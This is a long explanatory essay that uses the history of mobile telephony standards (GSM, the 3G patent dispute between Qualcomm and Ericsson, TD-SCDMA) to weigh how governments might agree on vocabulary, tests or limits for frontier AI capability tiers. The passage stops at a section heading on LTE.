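# Telecom standards bodies as a model for international coordination on frontier AI capability tiers

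## Standards, generations and capability tiers

Telecom standards bodies are organisations in which companies and governments agree on how telephones and networks must work. The two most important for mobile phones are the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), in which companies write the detailed technical specifications. Since the 1980s, competing states and firms have agreed on a new generation of mobile telephony about once a decade. The digital systems of the early 1990s were 2G, today's newest networks are 5G, and engineers are preparing 6G.

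Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has no settled arrangement of this sort. Developers and a few legislatures have set thresholds above which a model needs stronger safeguards, mostly separately. Some thresholds are based on what the model can do and others on how much computing went into it. Some writers have proposed 3GPP as a template for setting shared thresholds across borders. Whether that could work depends on what kind of agreement a shared threshold would be, and people who study standards have useful ways of distinguishing these kinds.

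### Why firms follow standards that no law requires

*Standard*, a page on the website of Croatia's standards body, HZN, formally defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that lays down rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) describes it more plainly as an agreed way of doing something. A specification is the detailed technical text engineers use to build compatible products. Lawyers use "standard" in almost the opposite sense, for open-ended tests such as reasonable care, and use "rule" for anything precise. As Mueller and Yoo point out, an engineering standard is much closer to a lawyer's rule.

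Standards in the engineering sense are voluntary. *Key Definitions* (2022), a handbook chapter from the American National Standards Institute, explains that the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade defines a "standard" as voluntary and a "technical regulation" as mandatory.

Companies often comply with standards because their customers insist on it. A phone that cannot connect to the local network is worth very little, however good its design, and each new phone that can connect makes the network more valuable to everybody already on it. Economists call this a network effect, and Swann (2010), in *The Economics of Standardization*, a review for the British government, observes that networks cannot function without compatibility. Standards also save buyers from having to check compatibility themselves. Someone who knows that a program is compatible with an operating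 system can buy it without trying it first.

Large buyers and legislators can also press firms to adopt standards. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) explains that most standards start out voluntary and become binding when a law or a contract adopts them. The report's *Overview* gives South Korea as an example of pressure through purchasing. From the 1960s the government there favoured products with the national certification mark when it bought goods, and firms adopted the standards to get the mark. Legislation can go further by accepting a standard as one way to prove that a product is safe, requiring conformity with the standard, or copying its text outright. A voluntary standard can therefore be very binding in practice, depending on who loses when a firm ignores it.

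### Compatibility, measurement and safety

Who loses depends in turn on what the standard is for. The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) *Conclusion* (2005) to a report on trade sorts standards by the problem they solve: network effects, buyers' poor information, or harm to other people. The World Bank has a similar scheme. Swann counts eight purposes, but the WTO's three are enough for comparing telephones with AI.

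A compatibility standard makes two devices work together. When Baltimore burned in 1904, fire crews from neighbouring cities could not fight the blaze effectively because their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants, as the WTO's *The economics of standards and trade* (2005) recounts. The International Organization for Standardization codified the dimensions and fittings of shipping containers in 1965, so a container that leaves Shanghai by ship can now leave Rotterdam by truck without being unpacked. Malcom McLean, the American trucking entrepreneur who held the patents, licensed them for free, which has rarely happened in mobile telephony. Firms may fight hard over which design becomes the standard, but the winning design is largely self-enforcing, because a company that builds an odd-sized container hurts mainly its own sales.

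A measurement standard makes two laboratories get the same number. India's first national sample survey, in 1950, found 143 systems of weight in the countryside, according to the World Bank. The government adopted the metric system in 1956 and made it compulsory by 1962. Common measures cut the cost of doing business and, as Swann adds, help makers of superior goods prove their quality. They don't determine what number is good enough, so two doctors can agree on a patient's temperature and still disagree about whether to send him home.

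A safety standard also sets what is acceptable. In mobile telephony, one such standard limits people's exposure to radio waves. An international commission publishes guidelines, and governments write them into national rules. Some governments choose stricter limits, according to the Digital Regulation Platform's *Technical standards for upcoming technologies* (2025), and an ITU study estimated that where limits were much stricter, up to 63 percent of the demand for mobile data could go unserved. Governments can agree on the physics and on how to measure exposure but still choose different limits, because they weigh a possible harm against slower phones differently.

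Voluntary compliance is also weakest on safety, because a firm that skimps on it keeps the saving while other people bear much of the harm. The World Bank prefers voluntary standards in most of the economy but would keep mandatory ones for matters such as health, safety and the environment. However, Swann warns that established firms can capture a safety standard and push it needlessly high to keep newcomers out, and this warning applies to any AI rule that the largest developers help to write.

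### Who does what in mobile telephony

Mobile telephony relies on all three kinds of standard, and four sorts of institution share the work.

The ITU decides what each generation of mobile technology must be able to do. It calls its families of mobile radio systems IMT, for International Mobile Telecommunications, and *3GPP meets IMT-2020* (Romano and Bertenyi, 2020) traces the series from IMT-2000 (3G) to IMT-2020 (5G). The requirements are performance figures for things like peak data rate, delay and energy efficiency, and engineers choose the design. An ITU expert group agreed on the figures for 6G by consensus in February 2026, and its parent group is due to approve them in December (ITU, *IMT-2030*, 2026). Companies, usually acting together, then submit a candidate technology, and outside evaluators check whether it meets the requirements.

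3GPP, whose members are companies, writes the specifications and issues them in dated packages called releases, several to a generation. The specifications cover how a phone and a mast exchange signals, as well as the core network behind the masts, which lies outside the ITU's radio requirements, as IEEE ComSoc's *IMT-2030 (“6G”) Minimum Technology Performance Requirements for Radio Interface Technologies* (2026) emphasises. According to 3GPP's *Generations of Mobile Standards*, a specification has no legal standing until seven standards bodies publish it as their own. Two of the seven are Japanese, and the others come from the United States, China, Europe, India and South Korea. China and the United States each get the same text from a domestic organisation, so neither has to adopt a foreign body's document.

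In a phone certification scheme, a laboratory runs conformance tests, which are pass-or-fail tests of whether the handset does what the specification requires. A handset that passes them all earns a certificate. Accreditation is the job of checking that the laboratories are competent. The World Bank advises governments to keep certification and accreditation apart, because a body that certifies products has a conflict of interest if it also decides who else may certify them. Under mutual recognition, governments accept results from one another's laboratories, so manufacturers don't have to repeat the same tests.

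The ITU coordinates radio spectrum internationally, but an operator needs a licence from its own government before it can transmit. ITU approval only makes a technology eligible for certain frequency bands. 3GPP's *IMT-2020 towards 'Beyond'* describes deployment as subject to national and regional policy. Because every operator needs a licence, governments can influence the outcome without writing any of the specification.

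### The vocabulary of AI tiers

AI has few international standards, about as many as a bag of chips according to the World Bank, but developers and lawmakers have built a working vocabulary.

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. For example, the threshold might be the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, and the safeguards might include tighter security around the model's files and closer checks on who uses it. Models between one threshold and the next form a capability tier, and the same duties apply to every model in a tier. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that links its thresholds to its safeguards.

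Testers find out which tier a model belongs in by running an evaluation suite, a set of tests that estimate what it can do. For the cyber threshold, the suite might contain a simulated company network for the model to break into. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability by giving it good prompts, tools, time and extra training. A model that fails to break in may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it too little time. Mueller and Yoo, who favour voluntary standards for governing AI, list evaluation procedures among the things such standards could cover. They expect the procedures to differ by application, since a self-driving car needs different tests from a system for medical diagnosis. A frontier model has no single application, so its testers have to start from particular dangers instead.

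A compute threshold avoids the difficulty of testing by imposing duties when a model's training uses more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model will be able to do.

Mobile generations and AI capability tiers both sort systems into numbered classes, but they give companies opposite incentives. Companies try to meet the minimum requirements for a mobile generation because they want to sell equipment as 5G, whereas an AI developer that crosses a capability threshold faces extra costs and restrictions. A handset maker therefore wants a test that shows the phone's best performance, while an AI developer whose model is near a threshold has some reason to prefer a weak test. Vehicle emission rules are more like AI tiers. According to the World Bank, the European Union, China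 and India each tightened theirs in numbered stages, which gave industry time to invest. But emission limits tighten by date for all new engines of a class, while the duties in an AI tier depend on what a particular model can do.

### What governments could agree on

If governments announced an agreement on AI capability tiers, they might have agreed on any of three things, each requiring a different amount of trust.

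The least demanding option is a shared vocabulary. In the cyber example, the parties would agree on which attacks count as serious and whether "unaided" still allows a person to choose the target. Each would still test its own models and decide for itself what to do about the results. The parties would give up little, and one that abused the terms would do limited damage, so governments that distrust each other could probably agree on a vocabulary.

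A shared test would require more, because the parties would have to use the same simulated network, tools and time limit, and accept one another's scores. Each would have to believe that the other's laboratory had tried hard to bring out the model's full ability, and that nobody had given the developer the tasks beforehand. The tasks are also sensitive, because a good test of hacking skill can reveal something about how to hack. As the World Bank observes, mutual recognition of ordinary product tests already depends on confidence in the other country's testing system. Accepting another party's scores on a shared AI test would require even more confidence.

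A shared limit is the most demanding arrangement. No party would release a model above the threshold without the agreed safeguards, even when a rival might gain by releasing one. Each party would need either to trust the others to hold back when doing so lost them money or military advantage, or to have a reliable way to detect violations.

A shared vocabulary and a shared test are measurement standards, and a shared limit is a safety standard. None of them is a compatibility standard. AI models in different tiers can still exchange messages, and a developer that ignores the tiers does not lose customers the way a maker of incompatible phones would. This is a reason to doubt that the success of mobile generations would carry over to AI automatically. Phone testing and certification may be the more useful precedent.

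Five questions help in comparing the cases, in telecom and in AI alike:

1. What did the parties gain by agreeing? Bigger markets and cheaper equipment give a firm strong reasons to stay in. A general reduction in risk is a weaker reason, because those who stay out enjoy it too.
2. Who set the bar? Company engineers, government officials and a single developer acting alone all have interests in where it sits.
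3. Who tested? A firm knows its own product best and also has the most to gain from a convenient result.
4. What followed from failing or staying out? It could be lost sales, a fine, the loss of a licence, or nothing at all.
5. How long did it take? The ITU published its framework for 6G in 2023, its experts agreed on the performance requirements in 2026, and the system's official name points to 2030. A frontier AI developer can bring out several new models in any one of those years.

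## GSM: European states agree on one system and one date

GSM is the digital mobile phone system that western European countries designed together in the 1980s and opened to paying customers in 1992. It became the dominant form of 2G. The initials first stood for the committee that designed it, the Groupe Spécial Mobile, and later for Global System for Mobile Communications. Governments had unusually direct control over the outcome because they owned nearly all the telephone companies.

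### State monopolies and their suppliers

In 1982 a typical European operator was a state monopoly that also regulated its own market. Dupuis (2007), who led the French delegation to the GSM committee, recalls in *Operators cooperation in early GSM standardisation* that these operators protected their national equipment manufacturers, most of which depended on their home markets.

Protection produced incompatible analogue systems. The Nordic countries shared NMT, Britain adapted an American design as TACS, and France, Germany and Italy developed their own. A phone bought in Stockholm did not work in Munich, and small production runs kept equipment expensive. *The Creation of Standards for Global Mobile Communication* (Hillebrand, Rosenbrock and Hauser, 2013) reports that only 7.4 million of Western Europe's more than 300 million people used an analogue mobile phone at the end of 1993.

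In 1979 an ITU conference allocated frequencies around 900 MHz to mobile services. Few countries were using them by 1982, so operators still had a chance to adopt a common system. That June the Netherlands warned CEPT, the association of western European postal and telecom administrations, that its members would soon fill the band with incompatible systems and lose their last chance that century to agree on one. The Nordic countries backed the Dutch, and the GSM committee first met that December.

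The GSM committee's prospects were not good. Haug (2007), who chaired it for its first ten years, recalls in *The Road To GSM* that CEPT rarely achieved unanimity and that its members often followed its voluntary standards poorly. In 1983, French and German manufacturers proposed a new Franco-German analogue standard instead, which Dupuis describes as a way to resist NMT and TACS because others had invented them.

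In the autumn of 1984, France and Germany dropped their planned analogue system, committed to whatever the committee designed, and paid for trials of digital radio. Italy and Britain joined them in 1985. The manufacturers' resistance had kept NMT and TACS out of France and Germany, which unintentionally helped by leaving the mobile market and the 900 MHz band there largely untapped.

### The trials and the Madeira dispute

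At the end of 1986 the French state laboratory CNET tested rival prototypes of the radio link in Paris. The committee had set six criteria: voice quality, efficient use of spectrum, the cost of the network, the cost of the phone, whether a hand-held phone was feasible, and how well the system could carry new services such as data. A digital system had to match analogue on all six and clearly beat it on at least one. Sweden complained that not every candidate had been able to use the laboratory's fading simulator, which imitates how a signal strengthens and weakens as a phone moves.

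The trials left two designs in contention. In both, phones on the same frequency took turns to transmit, a method called time division multiple access (TDMA). The narrowband design divided the spectrum into many thin channels with a few phones on each, and the wideband design put many phones on one broad channel. Manninen (2002), in *Elaboration of NMT and GSM Standards*, a history based on the committee's papers, reports that the two were equal on voice quality and new services. Narrowband won on the other four criteria and on two additional ones, technical risk and spectrum management. A wideband system was hard to fit into a band that analogue phones would still occupy for years and that some countries wanted to split between competing operators.

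When the committee met in Madeira in February 1987, 13 of the 15 administrations present or represented preferred narrowband. France and Germany held out for wideband, though they disputed neither the test results nor the finding that narrowband would meet their own needs. *3G Mobile Licensing Policy*, Selian's case study for the ITU, traces the split to manufacturers. Alcatel and SEL had invested heavily in wideband, Ericsson and Nokia in narrowband, and governments backed their own firms. The shared test had worked reasonably well as a measurement, but France and Germany accepted its results and were still unwilling to agree to narrowband.

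CEPT's rules required unanimity, so either France or Germany could veto the choice. The committee therefore adopted narrowband as a "working assumption", which let the engineers carry on, and asked both governments to reconsider "for the sake of European unity and the future of the GSM project". Manufacturers began to join the working groups that spring. According to *All agreed*, a company history from its rival Ericsson, Alcatel gave way after its head of mobile technology attended a seminar in Brussels in April and realised that narrowband would go ahead with or without his firm.

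On 19 May 1987 the ministers of the four large countries signed an agreement in Bonn. According to the Science Museum's *Official UK copy of the Bonn GSM mobile phone agreement, 1987*, it called for a single European standard and commercial service in all four countries by 1991. France obtained some technical changes, which made it easier for its minister to sign, whatever their engineering merit. The Swedish engineer Östen Mäkitalo told Ericsson's historians that a few of the changes were trivial and that the other countries accepted them for the sake of appearances. Dupuis values another French contribution far more highly, frequency hopping, in which a call jumps between channels so that it never stays long on a bad one. He believes that American technology would soon have overtaken GSM without it.

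Manninen doubts that the project was ever close to failing, though participants remember the Madeira meeting as the point when it nearly did. Officials had already agreed in late 1986 to force a decision by Easter, and a draft of the operators' purchasing agreement was under discussion at Madeira.

### A reserved band and a promise to buy

Governments now had a design and needed somebody to build it. They used two levers that a standards committee does not have.

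European states began with spectrum. *Council Directive 87/372/EEC of 25 June 1987* (Council of the European Communities, 1987) required member states to reserve two 9 MHz blocks of the 900 MHz band exclusively for a pan-European digital service by 1 January 1991, and to prepare to hand over the rest as demand grew. It defined the service only as digital, built to a common specification and open to visitors from other member states, with no engineering detail. The non-binding *Council Recommendation of 25 June 1987* (Council of the European Communities, 1987) added a timetable: service by 1991, the major cities by 1993 and the main routes between them by 1995. CEPT's radio committee, the ERC (1994), later explained that a commitment on frequencies would help give manufacturers and operators the confidence they needed to invest.

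The other lever was purchasing. On 7 September 1987, operators met in Copenhagen to sign a Memorandum of Understanding that British official Stephen Temple had proposed and largely written. Spain signed three days later, bringing the total to 15 operators from 13 countries, according to *Global Mobile Communication is 20 years old* (2007) by the GSMA, the operators' trade association that grew out of the memorandum. The signatories included Finland, Norway and Sweden, which were outside the European Community, so the memorandum covered countries that the directive could not bind.

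Temple told Ericsson's historians that the operators promised to use the common standard for their next networks and to put those networks into service in 1991. They also agreed to coordinate timetables for procurement, numbering plans, the introduction of new services and the principles for charging one another when customers travelled. The memorandum was voluntary, but the operators backed it four months later, in January 1988, by publishing invitations to tender.

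Manufacturers needed a promise to buy as well as a specification, because development was a large financial risk. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 27 July 1990* (1990), a competition ruling on a consortium of AEG, Alcatel and Nokia, reports that the three firms expected to spend 300 to 500 million Deutschmarks on development, most of it before they earned anything. They had only 15 possible customers, and a losing bidder would have little other use for the work. Under their contract, the consortium would dissolve at the end of 1992 if France, Germany or another important country had not chosen GSM.

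The common date also let operators order equipment at the same time. As Temple explains in Ingenia's *How to make a mobile technology revolution*, nobody buys a new kind of phone before there is a network for it, and there is little point in building a network while hardly anyone has the phones. If each operator had waited for the others to create a market, equipment would have stayed scarce and expensive. The committee rushed out about 3,000 pages of specifications for the tenders, and in the autumn of 1988 operators signed ten contracts for networks, which Hillebrand and colleagues call the point of no return.

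The operators also wanted free use of every essential patent, meaning any patent a company must use to build to the standard. They planned a "patent club" whose members would have access to one another's inventions. Manninen finds that the scheme failed, probably because the American manufacturer Motorola resisted it, and manufacturers were left to trade licences among themselves.

### What slipped

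The operators came close to their date partly by cutting what they had promised. In 1990 the committee realised it could not finish every planned feature in time, so it froze a first phase that covered telephone calls, roaming and little else. Most data services had to wait for a second phase, which the engineers completed in October 1995. The display of the caller's number, which the Council had wanted from 1991, was also left to the second phase.

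Phones were late as well. Governments still had to approve each model before anyone could sell it, under a system Europe later abandoned. The operators jointly commissioned a simulator for testing handsets, to avoid separate test rigs in every country. Yet in December 1990, weeks before the launch year began, the Council was still calling for an interim scheme for countries to recognize each other's phone approvals, according to a summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. In *GSM MOU*, Temple (2007) credits the German operator Mannesmann with driving the supply of handsets, because it had no choice.

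The Finnish operator Radiolinja made the first GSM call in 1991, according to the GSMA's *Our history*. *Milestones of the GSM/UMTS Development* (Hillebrand, 2007) dates the first commercial networks and hand-held phones to 1992. The launch slipped by about a year, a modest delay for a system that did not exist when the operators promised to launch it.

### From a European system to a world system

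GSM had a million users in 1993, 10 million in 1995, 100 million in 1998 and 2 billion in 2006, according to Hillebrand. *Evolution and Globalisation of the GSM/UMTS Standards from 1994 to 2000* (Hillebrand, 2007) shows that growth in Western Europe alone far exceeded what consultants had forecast for the European Commission in 1990. The Australian operator Telstra became the first signatory from outside Europe in 1993. By 1996 there were 167 networks in 94 countries.

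Later adopters joined for the same reasons as the founders, cheap equipment and roaming, but they also wanted a say in the specifications. China's government chose GSM as a national standard in 1994. Chinese operators soon found that one protocol could not handle networks as large as theirs, and they pressed their suppliers to write a Chinese version. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which had taken over the committee in 1989, prevented a split by inviting the operators to bring their requirements to its meetings. ETSI's rules allowed them only observer status at first, and later associate membership.

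GSM service in the United States had to be based on an American standard, so an American committee wrote its own edition. The two texts unintentionally diverged. In 1997 the two committees agreed to merge them, but every change then needed approval on both sides of the Atlantic. Hillebrand and colleagues considered both arrangements too awkward to last, and they helped persuade Europeans that the next generation needed a worldwide organisation.

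### What made agreement possible

The gains were large and everybody could share them, including the side that lost the argument over design. Alcatel's wideband system had been ruled out by May 1987, but in December the firm signed its agreement with AEG and Nokia to build narrowband equipment, which it could now sell across Western Europe. Alcatel lost some research money and a head start, but it kept its place in the market.

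The number of parties was also small. Four governments could settle a dispute that a committee working by consensus could not, and 15 buyers made up the entire initial market. Most of these buyers also helped write the standard and belonged to the governments that assigned the frequencies. An operator could hardly have hidden a failure to build its network, but a government that signed a limit on AI models might be able to break it in secret.

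People who have studied GSM disagree about who deserves the credit. Bach (2000), in *International Cooperation and the Logic of Networks*, emphasises the European Commission's leadership. Dupuis says the Commission helped little, and that its experts expected the committee to fail and doubted that digital technology was feasible. Both have a point, because the Commission proposed the directive that secured the spectrum, while operators and the four governments chose the radio design and made the promise to buy.

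### The case against a single mandated system

Critics can reply that Europe achieved unity by shutting out better technology. The main rival was code division multiple access (CDMA), which lets many calls share the same frequencies by giving each its own code. The American company Qualcomm brought it to market in the mid-1990s. Selian reports that the industry regarded CDMA as the superior radio technology, with more than three times the capacity of TDMA, and attributes GSM's popularity to roaming.

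European operators had little opportunity to try CDMA themselves, because the reserved frequencies were closed to it and governments awarded licences on the understanding that the holders would use GSM. The exclusivity also lasted a long time. An amendment to the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 25 June 1987* (1987) opened the 900 MHz band to other systems, but member states had until May 2010 to comply. Temple himself writes that ETSI deliberately slowed work on a faster European standard so that it would not compete with GSM, and turned it into the third generation instead.

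The objection is weaker for 1987 than for the years that followed, because CDMA was not yet on sale when the four ministers met. The United States, where operators could choose among several digital systems, also did not move to digital faster. According to ITU figures for 1999, GSM had 89 percent of subscribers in Europe, while in North America about 60 percent were still on analogue or other older systems and only 9 percent used CDMA. The comparison is not entirely fair, because North America already had a common analogue standard and so had less to gain from switching. Still, it suggests that in the 1990s European customers gained more from having one adequate system everywhere than they lost by missing a better one. The disadvantage came later, when CDMA had proved itself and Europe had to negotiate with the American company that held many of the patents.

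## 3G: a patent dispute and a compromise with several standards

The ITU wanted the third generation of mobile telephony to follow one standard worldwide, so that a traveller could use the same handset anywhere. Hjelm traces the project back to 1985 in *Standards and Intellectual Property Rights in the Age of Global Communication*. In 1992 an ITU conference identified frequencies around 2 GHz for the new system, later named IMT-2000. But in May 2000 the ITU approved five different radio designs. Qualcomm and Ericsson had each claimed patents on the other's preferred design and refused to license them, and the ITU could not make either company do so.

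### Two designs for two sets of networks

The ITU invited proposals in April 1997 and had ten designs for land networks by the end of June 1998. Most used CDMA, the code-based method that Qualcomm had proved in 2G networks in the United States and South Korea.

Ericsson, Nokia and the Japanese operator NTT DoCoMo backed W-CDMA (wideband CDMA). It suited GSM operators because they could keep their core network and much of the other equipment behind their masts. They needed new spectrum for it, which European governments had set aside. DoCoMo joined because no foreign operator had adopted Japan's 2G system and, as Marukawa (2014) reports in *Diminishing Returns to High-Tech Standards Wars*, the Japanese government pressed it to create or adopt an international standard this time. In January 1998 ETSI, the European institute in charge of GSM, chose W-CDMA for its main 3G frequency bands.

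Qualcomm and its allies proposed cdma2000, an upgrade of the 2G system cdmaOne. Operators already running cdmaOne, such as Sprint PCS in the United States, could move to cdma2000 without scrapping their investment, whereas W-CDMA would have required them to find a large block of spectrum and build new infrastructure.

The engineering differences were small by comparison. The two camps disagreed about whether all masts should be synchronized to the same clock, and above all about the chip rate, the speed at which a transmitter applies the code to the signal. W-CDMA started at 4.096 million chips per second and cdma2000 at 3.6864 million. W-CDMA's backers said they needed the higher rate for capacity, while cdmaOne operators said that anything above 3.6864 million would make their existing systems obsolete. In December 1998 Ericsson offered to lower W-CDMA's rate to 3.84 million, about 4 percent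 above cdma2000's. RCR Wireless' *Five Agree on 3G; Two Still Don't* reports that Qualcomm immediately rejected the offer and said the higher rate did not improve performance. In *'Holy War' Over the Future of Wireless* (Schiesel 1999), a Sprint PCS executive called the dispute political.

### How a patent becomes a veto

A manufacturer can't comply with a standard without using the patents essential to it, and a patent owner is normally free to refuse a licence. One owner can therefore block a standard that hundreds of companies support.

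Standards bodies try to prevent this by asking patent owners for a promise in advance. Under the ITU's policy, owners could waive their rights, promise to negotiate licences with anyone on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, or refuse both, in which case the ITU could not adopt the design. The industry calls the promise to negotiate a FRAND commitment, for fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory. An owner who makes it can no longer refuse to license the patent but can still charge for it. The ITU doesn't set the price. The companies work out what is "reasonable" between themselves, and the price can be high. Marukawa reports that Japanese firms that had no part in creating GSM paid fees of 6 to 10 percent of the price of each handset.

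Qualcomm warned ETSI in April 1998 that it would withhold its patents unless the European design became compatible with cdmaOne. In August it told ETSI that it was "not prepared to grant irrevocable licenses" on ETSI's terms (Qualcomm, 1998). In October it wrote to the ITU that it would license its patents for cdma2000 but not for W-CDMA or closely related designs.

Qualcomm set three conditions for changing its mind. The world had to adopt a single CDMA standard, and that standard had to work equally well with the American and GSM core networks. Where engineers disagreed, they had to choose the better proposal or, if neither was clearly better, the one closest to existing technology. Since the CDMA networks already in service used Qualcomm's system, this tie-break would have settled most ties in Qualcomm's favour. A Nokia executive complained in RCR Wireless' *Qualcomm Claims 3G IPRs in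 ITU Letter* that one company was holding the world "hostage to its particular business plan".

Ericsson responded by claiming patents on techniques that cdma2000 needed, including soft handoff, which keeps a call going as a phone moves between masts. It refused to license them to any company that did not reciprocate, and it denied that Qualcomm had any valid patents on W-CDMA. The ITU could not settle that question because its policy did not let it check whether a patent was valid. The European Patent Office revoked one of Qualcomm's cdmaOne patents in December 1998, but Qualcomm planned an appeal that could take 18 months, and the ITU was due to choose the main features of 3G just three months later. An unproven claim could therefore still be blocking a design when the ITU made its choice.

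### A deadline the ITU could not enforce

The ITU had told patent owners to declare their positions by 31 December 1998. Early that month it warned that, without a settlement, it might consider only designs based on TDMA, the older method used in GSM. That would have excluded W-CDMA and cdma2000, the two designs with the strongest industry support.

The companies let the deadline pass. The ITU's *Patent issues related to the radio transmission technologies for IMT-2000 radio interface* (1999), a circular to its members, lists 30 patent holders that offered licences for at least one design. Only Qualcomm and Ericsson refused licences for one or more designs. Under the rules, their refusals were enough to disqualify both leading designs, but by January the ITU was looking for ways to let the engineers carry on, according to RCR Wireless' *ITU Assessing IPR Stand-Off; CDG Offers New Compromise*.

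Operators had mostly stayed out of the dispute until then. In January, 14 of them, including China Telecom, DoCoMo and Sprint PCS, sent the ITU an open letter asking it to continue its work and calling on manufacturers to license their patents on FRAND terms. In February, the ITU (1999) suggested that its members might prefer "a pragmatic approach" to the rule. Representatives of 34 companies and 14 countries met near Kuala Lumpur that month to look for such an approach, but they failed to agree.

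### The threat of a trade war

The dispute had also become a quarrel between governments. In December 1998 the European Union adopted a decision requiring each member state to license at least one operator of UMTS, the European 3G system that used W-CDMA. Five days later, according to Ericsson's *A new fight*, the United States sent a sharp letter to Martin Bangemann, the European commissioner for telecommunications, signed by Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, Commerce Secretary William Daley, Trade Representative Charlene Barshefsky and William Kennard, who chaired the American telecom regulator. They feared that Europe would shut out American technology before the ITU chose a standard. An unnamed American official told Schiesel that Europeans seemed to want to repeat the conditions that had made GSM dominant.

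Bangemann replied on 15 January, promising that the Commission would not interfere with the ITU's timetable and complaining that American spectrum policy kept foreign firms out, as RCR Wireless' *Clinton Administration Urges EU to Leave 3G to the ITU* reports. The Commission maintained that governments had to license one UMTS operator but could license other systems as well. The Americans replied that few investors would pay for a network whose customers could not roam across the continent, according to Gregson (1999) in *EC Maintains Support of Pan-European W-CDMA Network*. Both sides had a point, because the rule allowed other systems but could still determine which one was built.

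Members of Congress then urged the administration to use Super 301, a procedure that can end in trade sanctions. But at a meeting in Charlotte, North Carolina, in February, American and European executives, including some from Qualcomm and Ericsson, agreed that Washington should not start a case. They also agreed to pursue an umbrella CDMA standard with three modes, from which each operator could choose. Ericsson's *A stroke of genius* describes this as an arrangement in which nobody had to lose face. The agreement left the chip rate unresolved, and the Sprint PCS executive complained in RCR Wireless' *Qualcomm, Ericsson Talk* that the operators were "still where we were many months ago".

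### The settlement of March 1999

The ITU's radio experts met in Fortaleza, Brazil, in March and approved the main features of what they called a single flexible standard with a choice of radio methods. Hjelm writes that no other option could have won consensus. The patent refusals still stood, so the experts added a note that patents might block the CDMA designs (ITU, 1999).

Six days later, on 25 March, Ericsson and Qualcomm announced a settlement. They dropped their lawsuits, licensed their patents to each other and promised FRAND licences to the rest of the industry. They also backed one CDMA standard with three optional modes, and Ericsson bought Qualcomm's network equipment business. The cross-licences still required royalties on CDMA phones, according to Qualcomm (1999). Qualcomm gave up its demand for a single converged design, but cdma2000 survived and Qualcomm could also collect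 royalties on the rival technology. Ericsson, the only large manufacturer without a cdmaOne licence, had been losing handset sales as a result and could now sell to both camps.

Ericsson's director of EU affairs told European Sources Online that the lesson was that "industry would solve it without interference", but this gives the industry too much credit. The two companies were due in a Texas court in April, and both the ITU's decision and the American government's list of trade barriers were due on 31 March. Their largest customers had also publicly demanded a settlement.

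A group of 35 operators and 12 manufacturers settled the chip-rate dispute that spring by letting each design keep its own rate, 3.84 million chips per second for W-CDMA and 3.6864 million for cdma2000. According to the ITU's *Major progress in Beijing on standardization of IMT-2000* (1999), they also set common parameters meant to make it cheap to build phones that could use every mode on either core network. The harmonised standard therefore kept the difference the companies had fought over, and handset makers had to deal with it.

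### A family of five and two rival projects

The ITU's member states unanimously gave the designs final approval in May 2000. The ITU (2000) said that the industry had overcome the fragmentation of the wireless world, but the approved designs had very different prospects.

| Design | Main backers | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| W-CDMA | Ericsson, Nokia, NTT DoCoMo | 945 million subscribers at the end of 2011 |
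| cdma2000 | Qualcomm, Lucent | 626 million subscribers at the end of 2011 |
| TD-SCDMA, grouped with a similar European design | China, Siemens | 51 million subscribers at the end of 2011, nearly all in China |
| EDGE | American TDMA operators | Became an enhancement of GSM |
| DECT | ETSI | Used mainly for cordless phones |

The subscriber figures come from Marukawa, who adds that 3G had only 28 percent of the world's mobile subscribers ten years after it began. 2G had reached 95 percent within ten years of its own start.

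The detailed specifications also came from two places. ETSI's members had voted in September 1998 to create 3GPP, which would write specifications for W-CDMA and the evolving GSM core network. 3GPP's *20 Years* (2018) recounts that nearly 93 percent supported the idea, but at first only 63 percent, too few to pass the measure, would let the new body take over development of GSM's core network. The members then passed a compromise that kept some European GSM work at ETSI. Five standards organisations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement in Copenhagen that December. South Korea surprised observers by joining, because its 2G networks all used Qualcomm's technology. With the patent dispute still unresolved, the partners agreed to encourage their members to warn early if they were unwilling to license an essential patent.

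The supporters of cdma2000 founded a parallel project, 3GPP2, a month later. Japanese and South Korean standards bodies took part in both. The operators who had settled the chip rate recommended that the two projects consider merging by December 2000, but the projects never merged.

### TD-SCDMA and the price of a national design

China was the first developing country to have its own mobile standard accepted by the ITU. Its design, TD-SCDMA, takes turns sending and receiving on a single band, while the main versions of W-CDMA and cdma2000 use a pair of bands. A state research academy submitted it in June 1998, when leading Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei and ZTE had little experience with wireless equipment. In *Chinese Experience with Global 3G Standard-Setting*, Whalley, Zhou and An (2009) attribute TD-SCDMA's success partly to Siemens, which switched its support to the Chinese design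 after its own lost to W-CDMA in Europe. They also credit China's skill in presenting TD-SCDMA as a third standard alongside the European and American ones. The ITU had first hoped to merge the CDMA proposals into one standard and the single-band proposals into another. Once it had accepted more than one competing design, it had little reason to reject China's.

China wanted to pay less in foreign licence fees and to build up its own industry. ITU approval did not bring TD-SCDMA any customers, so the government had to find some. According to Marukawa, it put 700 million yuan into development and gave TD-SCDMA nearly as much spectrum as its two rivals combined. It also held back all 3G licences until 2009, eight years after the first W-CDMA service, and made China Mobile, the country's largest operator, use TD-SCDMA although the company preferred W-CDMA. China Mobile had more than 70 percent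 of China's 2G customers but won only about 40 percent of the country's 3G customers up to 2012, partly because few handsets worked on its network. Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014) puts the company's total spending on TD-SCDMA at about 200 billion yuan. According to Kinney's *RIP*, the company had reportedly decided by the end of 2014 to stop expanding the network.

### How the market settled on LTE

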